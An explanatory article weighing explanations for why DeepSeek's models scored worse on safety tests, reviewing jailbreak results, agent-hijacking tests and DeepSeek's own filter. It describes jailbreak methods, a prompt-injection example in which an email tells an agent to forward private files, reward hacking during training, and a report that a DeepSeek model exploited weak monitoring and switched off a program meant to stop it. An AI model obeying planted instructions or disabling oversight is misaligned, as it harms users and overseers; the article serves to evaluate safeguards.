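# Why DeepSeek's models did worse on safety tests: the competing explanations

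## DeepSeek's models and how safeguards are tested

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models and releases most of them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems. Security firms and academic groups soon began testing how R1 responded to harmful requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, later tested DeepSeek models too. The testers agreed that R1 was easier to misuse than the leading US models.

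Most of them measured that gap without isolating its cause. A typical tester sent the same requests to R1 and a handful of US models, then counted the harmful answers. But R1 differs from a model such as GPT-4o in its underlying network, its training data, its reasoning training, its developer's priorities and the law that developer works under. A count of harmful answers cannot show which of these differences mattered. Researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one respect, and a few pairs of DeepSeek's own models come close.

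### The family tree

Most of the models in this dispute were built from one base model, V3-Base. A base model is a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text. V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), mostly Chinese and English. Developers then turn a base model into an assistant through a shorter phase called post-training. DeepSeek post-trained V3-Base in two different ways to produce V3, an ordinary chat model, and R1. R1 therefore started from V3-Base, although people often describe the chat model V3 as its starting point.

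DeepSeek (2025) dates its main releases as follows.

| Model | Release | Starting point | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | V3-Base | No |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | V3-Base | Yes |
| R1-Distill (six small models) | With R1 | Qwen and Llama models | Yes |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | An update of R1 | Yes |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | V3-Base, after more training on long documents | Yes, with a mode that skips the reasoning |
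| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | The base of V3.1, after more training | Yes, with a mode that skips the reasoning |
| V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 (preview) | A new base model | Yes, with a mode that skips the reasoning |

V3 and R1 share a base, which makes them useful for testing whether reasoning training weakened refusals, but V3 also had some reasoning training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on mathematics and programming answers from internal models of the R1 series. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and the effect of such data can be large. When DeepSeek tried it on an older model, V2.5, the score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2 and the average answer roughly doubled in length. DeepSeek then chose milder settings for V3 to keep answers short. R1's training also reused part of V3's data. A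 difference in refusals between the two models is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning training than it would be if their training had not overlapped in these ways.

Despite their name, the R1-Distill models are separate from R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the examples it had prepared for R1. They have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. According to DeepSeek's main paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), five of the six starting models had no general assistant training. Only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was a finished assistant with refusals that Meta had trained into it, so it is the only one for which a before-and-after comparison can directly show what distillation did to existing refusals.

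V3.1 made another comparison possible because it is a hybrid model, which DeepSeek described at launch as "one model, two modes". The same parameters answer with or without a chain of thought, depending on a marker in the prompt. According to DeepSeek's model card, its base is the original V3 base trained on about 839 billion more tokens to handle long documents. A tester can switch the reasoning off and hold everything else fixed to isolate the effect of the written chain of thought on a given answer, but not the effect of reasoning training, since both modes use parameters that have been through it.

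DeepSeek changed its training method for V3.2. It first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, agent tasks and other domains, and used them to write training data for the final model. It then merged reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training into a single stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) presents the merger as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose in one stage of training what it learned in an earlier one. Catastrophic forgetting may also explain lost refusals, though DeepSeek does not make that connection.

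DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, from scratch on 33 trillion tokens rather than building on V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it also replaced the merged reinforcement learning stage of post-training with distillation from more than ten of its own specialist models. V4 Pro has one mode without reasoning and two reasoning modes with different levels of effort. If it refuses more or less often than R1 did, the new base model, the new post-training method and a year of other changes are all possible reasons.

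### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained from V3-Base using reinforcement learning alone, without first showing the model any worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers.

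The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares their rewards, $r_1$ to $r_{16}$. Answer $i$ gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a US math competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

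R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek developed R1 to fix these problems and trained it in four stages.

In the first stage, the cold start, DeepSeek collected a few thousand problems, had R1-Zero solve them and kept the readable solutions with correct answers. V3 rewrote these in a conversational style, and human annotators checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems with checkable answers, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. The reward at this stage did not take harm into account.

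For the third stage, supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek used the model from stage two to write new solutions and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The full collection had 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 177,812 classed as general. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base, rather than the stage-two model, on this collection, and used the same collection to train the R1-Distill models. The final R1 therefore learned the stage-two skills from examples written by an earlier version, which is a form of distillation. This makes it harder to separate "reasoning training" from "distillation" in R1.

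The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, in which DeepSeek also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained one scoring model to judge which of two answers was more helpful, and another to label an answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, but the safety score also covered the chain of thought, so an R1 that worked out a dangerous procedure in its reasoning and then declined to repeat it should, in principle, have scored badly. DeepSeek used the general prompts and their scoring models for only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against such scores led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without doing what the scorer was meant to measure.

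### Refusals and filters

A refusal is a response in which a model declines to carry out a request. A base model's training does little to encourage refusals, because it rewards only plausible continuations of text. Developers usually add refusals in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, mixed in with many ordinary requests paired with useful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model answers harmful requests, and a scoring model or human raters score the answers. As with mathematics problems, if some of the 16 answers refuse and the others comply, the refusals receive a positive advantage and become more common.

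Training gives the model a statistical tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a rule. In R1's last stage, each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and the model's response earned the matching reward. The model therefore had to learn from the prompt itself which behaviour would be rewarded. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording may look more like a prompt from the helpfulness set, in which case the model fails to refuse. Later training can also weaken the tendency. DeepSeek warned in the R1 paper that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections.

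Refusals of this sort are model-level safeguards, which are stored in the model's parameters and included in every downloaded copy. System-level safeguards are filters that a host runs around the model. One may check the user's message before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. DeepSeek calls its own filter a risk control system. In November 2026 DeepSeek (2026) began to offer the safety checks from its own app to outside developers, and made them compulsory for public-facing apps that use the service. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on rented hardware gets the refusals but none of the filters. Tests of the weights and tests of the app therefore measure different things, even when the press describes both as tests of "DeepSeek".

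### What the tests measure

The simplest test is the direct request, a harmful request made without disguise. It shows whether the model has learned to refuse that kind of request at all. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. It tests how well the refusal holds up against someone trying to get around it. Many models do well on direct requests and badly on jailbreaks.

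Agent hijacking is a different kind of failure. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading email or running code. An attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read, to make it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The user's request is harmless, and the agent's refusal training may not cover the planted instruction. The agent has to distinguish the user's instructions from other text that looks like instructions. Hijacking results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model refuses harmful requests, and it would be a mistake to average the two kinds of result.

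For all of these tests the usual measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that got the response the attacker wanted}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides which responses count as successful attacks. Suppose a tester sends a model 40 harmful requests. The model refuses ten, gives vague or useless answers to six, and gives the harmful content in the other 24. The attack success rate is 24/40, or 60%, and the refusal rate is 10/40, or 25%. The two rates don't add up to 100% because the six vague or useless answers count toward neither. A stricter or more lenient judge would classify some of those six answers, or some of the 24, differently, which would change the attack success rate.

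Many testers took their requests from a public collection called HarmBench. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced the collection for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, because earlier evaluations had used requests and scoring methods too different to compare. The paper reports results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes how the requests are sorted by subject (such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm) and by form. Some stand alone, some come with a realistic context, some involve images, and some ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench also includes a model trained to judge responses, which agrees with human judges about as often as GPT-4 does. A single percentage for the whole set gives a copyright violation the same weight as help with a weapon, so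 two models with the same score may carry very different risks.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a reference model to compare it with, and the choice of reference model depends on the purpose of the comparison. When CAISI (2026) compared the cost of running V4 Pro with that of US models, it excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. There is no equally obvious rule for choosing a reference model in safety comparisons. A tester who compares R1 with the most heavily safeguarded US model will tend to find a wider gap than one who compares it with another open-weight model.

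### The competing explanations

People have proposed five explanations for the gap, and more than one may be true. The first is that reasoning training weakened R1's refusals by rewarding the model for solving whatever problem a prompt contained. The second is that a model distilled from other models' answers learns their skills but not their refusals. Some critics think that DeepSeek put little effort into safety and spent its resources on capability. Others think that Chinese regulation directed the company towards politically sensitive content and away from the harms that Western testers check. The last explanation is that the tests themselves produced part of the gap, through the choice of prompts, attacks, judges and reference models, and through testing some models with their filters and others without.

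## What outside testers reported, from R1 to V4

Outside testers began publishing within a week of R1's release. On 27 January 2025, the threat-intelligence firm KELA called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reported. KELA said its researchers had jailbroken the model into helping with ransomware, toxins and explosives. Such examples show that a model can fail, but comparing it with other models requires sending them all the same requests and counting the failures, which Cisco did a few days later.

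### Jailbreaking R1

Cisco published its test on 31 January 2025. The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and from Robust Intelligence, a security company that is now part of Cisco. They picked 50 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests at random and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each one. The algorithm found a jailbreak that worked on R1 for every request.

Cisco ran the same test on several US models and charted the results. Futurism highlighted the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) highlighted the figure for OpenAI's o1-preview.

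| Model | Developer | Reasoning model? | Requests with a successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | No | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Yes | 13 of 50 (26%) |

R1 came last, but only two requests behind Llama 3.1, another open-weight model. The US models differed far more from one another than Llama did from R1. Several commenters on Cisco's post pointed this out, while most press coverage led with the 100% figure.

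That figure is also easy to misread. Cisco defines its attack success rate as the share of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak, so a request counts against the model even if the model refused several earlier attempts. Cisco does not say how many attempts it allowed. It does compare the algorithm with its earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one model writes candidate prompts and another scores them, and the method then drops the weak candidates and develops the strong ones. Repeated attempts raise the rate quickly. If a model gives in to 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives in at least once in 20 attempts is

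$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

So R1's score means that an automated attacker eventually found a prompt that worked for every harmful request, though R1 may have refused other prompts along the way. The 50 prompts in the test were the harmful requests, and the algorithm wrote the jailbreaks. Dyos mistakenly described the 50 prompts themselves as jailbreaks.

Cisco used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. It describes R1's failures as "affirmative" answers, which need not contain correct and usable instructions. It set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 to make the results reproducible. The whole assessment cost less than $50. In its post, Cisco does not say whether it used DeepSeek's own service or ran the weights elsewhere. It also gives no result for the same 50 requests without a jailbreak, so the test does not show whether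 R1 would refuse them when asked directly.

Cisco suggested that the methods DeepSeek used to keep training cheap "may have compromised" R1's safety mechanisms. It named distillation, reinforcement learning and the model's checking of its own chain of thought. It reported no experiment to support this, such as running the same attack on V3, which shares a base model with R1.

Its own results also fit the suggestion poorly. The model that resisted best, o1-preview, was the only other reasoning model in the test, and Llama 3.1 did nearly as badly as R1 without any comparable reasoning training. Reasoning training might still have weakened R1 in particular, but these numbers give no sign that it weakens models in general. The mention of distillation is odder still. Cisco's post explains distillation as the way DeepSeek made smaller models out of R1. That happened after DeepSeek had trained R1,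 so it can't have affected R1's score. (R1 did learn from examples written by an earlier version of itself, but Cisco does not discuss this.)

A Cisco vice-president, DJ Sampath, gave Wired a different explanation, which TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes. Sampath thought DeepSeek had built the model cheaply and had perhaps not invested in working out what protections it needed. One reader of Cisco's post had made much the same objection to the official account, arguing that "compromised" implied the training had damaged something, when DeepSeek might never have put much safety training in. Cisco's test could not distinguish between these explanations. If reasoning training did the damage, V3 should refuse more reliably than R1. If DeepSeek did little safety work on either model, both should be weak.

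### Harmful requests without a jailbreak

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested something closer to ordinary misuse than an attack with an optimising algorithm. They had early access to a test version of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, through OpenAI's safety testing programme. They sent it 1,260 harmful prompts starting on 21 January 2025, and sent the same prompts to a DeepSeek model a week later.

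Their tool ASTRAL had generated the prompts the previous November. It produced three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, or 1,260 in total. The subjects included terrorism and privacy violation, the styles included slang, misspellings and technical language, and the persuasion techniques included citing an expert. Some prompts used role-play, which is common in jailbreaks, but the tool did not keep rewriting a prompt until it worked, so the set falls somewhere between direct requests and jailbreaks.

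GPT-3.5 labelled each answer safe, unsafe or unknown. The researchers then read every answer labelled unsafe or unknown. They did not check the answers labelled safe, so they may have missed some harmful ones from both models. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from the DeepSeek model (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

Two features of the set-up change what that ratio means. The first is which DeepSeek model the researchers tested. Their hardware could not run the full R1, so they used R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The 12% is therefore not a direct measurement of R1. It could have been useful evidence about distillation if the researchers had also tested the original Llama model on the same prompts, but they did not.

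The other is how they counted blocked requests. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%) with a policy-violation message, apparently before o3-mini saw them, and the researchers counted all 565 as safe. Nothing filtered the prompts to the DeepSeek model, which ran on the researchers' own server. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge this and say they in effect tested OpenAI's whole system rather than o3-mini alone.

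If the blocked prompts are left out, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe answers to 695 prompts, or 2.2%, which would reduce the ratio to between five and six. But this isn't a fair comparison either, because the filter did not block prompts at random. It may have removed blatant requests that o3-mini would have refused anyway, or the ones most likely to get a harmful answer. To match the DeepSeek model's 151 unsafe answers, o3-mini would have had to answer 136 of the blocked prompts unsafely, or about one in four. That seems unlikely given how it handled the rest, though the study's data can't rule it out.

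The same group's earlier work offers a better comparison. The researchers had run these prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o when, they say, OpenAI's service did not block prompts in this way. The judge flagged 59 unsafe answers from GPT-4 and 79 from GPT-4o. The researchers had not confirmed those by hand, so the matching figure for the DeepSeek model is the 161 answers the judge flagged before any manual check. On that basis, the DeepSeek model gave between two and three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 appeared to do worse than the DeepSeek model.

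So a gap remains without the filter, but it is much smaller than tenfold. The unsafe answers also differed in severity, which the count doesn't show. Many of o3-mini's were borderline cases that the researchers had to debate, while most of the DeepSeek model's were clear-cut and many went into excessive detail. The DeepSeek model did worst on financial and property crime, followed by violence, terrorism and hate speech. It did better on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content. Arrieta and colleagues attribute much of o3-mini's good result to OpenAI's filter. Their only explanation for the DeepSeek model's poor result is that it seems badly aligned on the subjects where it did worst.

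### The US government's tests

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025) summarises tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, without any filter that DeepSeek might add.

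Based on CAISI's measurements, NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, even though V3.1 came out three months later and was DeepSeek's newest model at the time. Whatever DeepSeek changed in May to make R1-0528 somewhat more resistant did not fully carry over to V3.1.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in the evaluation, public jailbreaks got detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects from DeepSeek's models in 95 to 100% of tests, and from the US models in 5 to 12%. DeepSeek's range starts slightly above NIST's 94%, so the two sources probably describe different sets of requests or different ways of scoring. The gap between DeepSeek's models and the US models is similar in both.

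The result for gpt-oss would be especially informative because gpt-oss, like DeepSeek's models, is open-weight. If it had also scored near 94%, that would suggest open-weight models are easy to jailbreak wherever they come from. NIST's summary gives a single figure for "U.S. reference models" and does not list the models behind it. If that figure is the average of all four US models, gpt-oss cannot have complied with more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused them all. Open weights alone would then not explain a rate of 94%. This reasoning fails if CAISI left gpt-oss out of the jailbreak test.

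CAISI found a much wider gap between DeepSeek and the weakest US models than Cisco did. Cisco found two US models above 80%, while CAISI found none above 12%, if Ticong's range covers them all. The US models CAISI tested were newer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had had more time to train them against public jailbreaks. Cisco also used an algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each request, while CAISI used jailbreaks already in circulation, and a model that resists those can still fail against a search.

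NIST's summary gives no technical cause for the gap. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This political framing is a good reason to look closely at how CAISI chose its reference models, but it has little bearing on how often R1-0528 answered. CAISI's full report was more cautious than the announcement. According to MeriTalk, CAISI wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other.

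### Agent hijacking

CAISI also tested whether planted instructions could take over an AI agent. It used AgentDojo, a public framework for such tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

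Success rates on single tasks give a better idea of the scale than ratios do. Ticong reports that agents running on R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, in another set of tests, agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model sent none. The ratio is about nine in the first case and has no finite value in the second. When the US rate is this close to zero, a few more or fewer successful attacks on the US models can greatly change a headline ratio like "12 times", while the percentages change much less.

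CAISI's own experience gives reason for caution about the low US rates. In a post on how to run hijacking tests, CAISI describes an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI developed new attacks for that model, the attacks' success rate rose sharply. A developer can train a model against public attacks, and the model will then score better on a test that uses only those attacks. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how much work US developers had put into defending against known attacks. That would still benefit users, since most attackers start with what is public.

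Later hijacking results for DeepSeek look better, though nobody has shown that the models improved. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of DeepSeek's agent software. One judge counted 819 runs (5.6%) as fully hijacked and another counted 772 (5.3%). They disagreed much more about partial compliance, which the first judge found in 2.0% of runs and the second in 7.3%. The first judge found that 68.4% of runs ended in an explicit refusal. Both hijacking rates are far below CAISI's 37% and 48%, but the tests used different tasks, attacks and software around the model.

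In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group also found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But deceptive instructions could still mislead the model during a long task, and it could take advantage of weak monitoring and switch off a program meant to stop it. Those failures concern how the model behaves as an agent, and provide little evidence about whether it refuses harmful requests.

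### V3.2 and V4 Pro

By V3.2, DeepSeek's main model refused nearly all direct harmful requests in at least one large benchmark. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 0.33% of harmful requests without jailbreaks and 9.6% with them. Without jailbreaks, it had no failures in five of the six subject areas and a 2% failure rate in the sixth, which covered sexual content and minors.

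The same benchmark includes V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek tuned for long and difficult reasoning. It gave unsafe answers to 11.67% of the plain requests and 45.33% of the jailbreaks.

| Model | No jailbreak | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.6% |
| V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

*ForesightSafety Bench* suggests that Speciale may have "structural defects" in its safety mechanisms, but does not test what they might be. Because the two models come from the same developer and the same generation, the contrast between them shows that choices in post-training can change the refusal rate a great deal. It also rules out any explanation that treats all of DeepSeek's models as equally weak. It doesn't show which choice mattered, since Speciale may have had more reasoning training, less safety training or both.

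V3.2's 9.6% is also far below the 94% that CAISI had measured for R1-0528, but a test of V3.2's successor, V4 Pro, makes a large improvement hard to believe. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported the test for FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026). V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but each of the three jailbreaks they tried succeeded almost every time.

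| Attack | What the attacker must control | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak, reused | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A new jailbreak | The user's message and the system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Another new jailbreak | Both messages and the opening of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The system message is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. None of the attacks required machine-learning expertise, and no attack fell below 98% in any subject area.

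A jailbroken model sometimes complies but gives vague or wrong answers, which limits the harm. Struppek and colleagues checked for this and found that V4 Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. This makes their result more serious than a high compliance rate alone. They do not name their judge or give the number of prompts, although a rate of 99.6% would fit one failure in about 250. They also tested no US model, so the study shows that V4 Pro's safeguards are brittle but not how they compare with those of US models.

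Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, the paid service through which developers send requests to the model. Their attacks therefore got past whatever protection DeepSeek was running on that service in May 2026, as well as the refusals trained into the model. DeepSeek began offering its app's safety checks to outside developers six months later.

The 100% result came from a jailbreak that someone had written for V3.2 and shared on social media. It worked on V4 Pro without changes. V3.2 can therefore do well on average against a benchmark's jailbreaks even though a single prompt that anyone can copy defeats both it and V4 Pro. An average over many weak attacks hides this weakness.

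Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. They do not investigate its cause. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro from scratch, so the model cannot have inherited the weakness through V3.2's parameters. The weakness may have come from similar safety data or a similar way of training refusals. But jailbreaks often work on models from unrelated developers too, so the fact that this one worked on both V3.2 and V4 Pro may not be evidence of anything specific to DeepSeek.

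### Better refusals, same weakness to jailbreaks

Put in order of release, the results suggest that DeepSeek's models became much better at refusing direct requests and remained easy to jailbreak.

| Model | Release | Tester | Unsafe answers, no jailbreak | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | Cisco | Not reported | 100% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | January 2025 | Arrieta and colleagues | 12% | Not tested |
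| R1-0528 | May 2025 | CAISI | Not in NIST's summary | 94% |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | *ForesightSafety Bench* | 0.33% | 9.6% |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | Struppek and colleagues | 0% | 98–100% |

The evidence for improvement is weaker than it looks in the table, because none of these testers gave R1 and V4 Pro the same direct requests. The 12% comes from a distilled model and from prompts that included role-play and milder subjects such as controversial politics. The 0% comes from requests about weapons and terrorism, which most developers train their models to refuse first. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change of questions. V3.2's result is the best reason to think the progress is real, because V3.2 refused almost everything in *ForesightSafety Bench*, which covered a wider range of subjects, including privacy, misinformation and hate speech.

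The weakness to jailbreaks is better supported, since three separate groups found rates above 90% using different attacks on models from 2025 and 2026. V3.2's 9.6% is the exception, and the public jailbreak plausibly explains it.

This pattern counts against some of the explanations. V4 Pro is a reasoning model and refuses every direct request, which would be hard to explain if reasoning training inevitably destroyed refusals or if DeepSeek had done no safety training at all. The weakness also can't simply come with being a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's model appeared potentially more robust to both jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

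## Testing the weights alone or the whole service

The 94% and 8% in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak results may come from testing two different kinds of product. CAISI ran the weights of R1-0528 alone, with no protection beyond the refusals DeepSeek had trained into the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, and their developers can add filters to them. If a filter stops a harmful answer from GPT-5, an outside tester sees a refusal and credits the model, even if the model itself complied.

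Such filters are common. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests seven hosted models from four US developers, notes that these companies can and usually do add layers of defence beyond a model's safety training. A filter can have a large effect on a test. OpenAI's blocked nearly half of the prompts that Arrieta and colleagues sent to o3-mini. Most of the reported gap may therefore be between filtered and unfiltered systems, which would make it weak evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

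Hartford, who releases uncensored models, used a version of this argument against CAISI in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford thinks the weakness is not specific to DeepSeek because "open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones". The essay offers no measurements to support this. DeepSeek has published measurements from tests of R1 and V3 with and without its own filter.

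### DeepSeek's risk control system

DeepSeek describes its risk control system in a safety supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. It works in three steps:

1. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a fixed list of keywords that often come up in safety and ethics. If nothing matches, the check ends there.
2. If a keyword matches, the system pastes the user's question and the model's answer into a prepared prompt and sends it to V3. The prompt lists 11 safety standards. V3 has to analyse the answer first and then give the number of each standard it violates, or −1 if there are none.
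3. The system uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

The first of the 11 standards, on jailbreaks, warns V3 that a user may have manipulated the model through role-play or leading questions. It counts unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. Other standards cover weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech and private data. The list goes well beyond the misuse that Western testers usually check. It also bars swearing, predictions of stock market crashes, unverified investment advice and ways around network restrictions, and it requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

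Although people can jailbreak V3 too, its task as the reviewer is easier than R1's. V3 reads a finished answer, under instructions to look for manipulation, and if a jailbreak got R1 to write out a dangerous procedure, that procedure is usually in plain view. The keyword list seems to be the weaker part, because a harmful request that contains none of the listed words never reaches V3.

### R1 and V3 with the filter on and off

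DeepSeek ran HarmBench on both models, using GPT-4o as the judge. Scores are the percentage of responses that counted as safe, and DeepSeek counted anything its filter blocked as safe.

| Model | Weights alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| R1 | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1, chain of thought hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |

Four models from other developers scored between 72.7 (GPT-4o) and 84.0 (o1). R1 scored far below all four without the filter and above them with it.

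The last row matters when comparing R1 with a US reasoning model such as o1, because users can read R1's raw chain of thought but OpenAI hides o1's. Hiding R1's reasoning raised its score by 23 points, presumably because the judge then saw only the final answer. In the responses whose ratings improved, R1 had put the harmful material in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.

DeepSeek blames R1's low HarmBench score on requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, but these can explain only part of it. Of HarmBench's 400 text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, so R1 would have lost 25 points by failing all of them, and it lost 65. DeepSeek also averages HarmBench with five other benchmarks, on each of which R1 scored at least 94.8, which raises the unfiltered average to 85.9. One of those five measures social bias, which has little to do with misuse. DeepSeek gives separate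 results with and without the filter only for HarmBench.

The more useful numbers come from DeepSeek's in-house test. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled a response "unsafe" if it broke the safety standards, "safe" if it engaged with the question and warned the user about the risks, and "rejected" if it was a bare refusal by the model or a block by a filter. DeepSeek compared a sample of these labels with human judgments and found agreement above 95%.

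It then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran the test again.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
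| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

In the paper's main text, DeepSeek calls R1's own safety "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for plain questions, where the two models score about three points apart, but under jailbreaks the gap is 55 points.

The supplement's praise for R1's handling of questions about illegal behaviour is also too generous. It fits only the filtered version, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, more than any other model in the test. Unfiltered R1 did about as well as unfiltered V3 on discrimination (19.7% unsafe against 20.3%) and somewhat worse on ethical questions (16.9% against 13.1%). Most of its deficit was in illegal behaviour (28.9% against 17.3%) and harm to people (32.5% against 17.5%).

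### How much of the gap comes from the filter

DeepSeek's jailbreak results let readers separate the filter's effect from the model's, at least for these two models.

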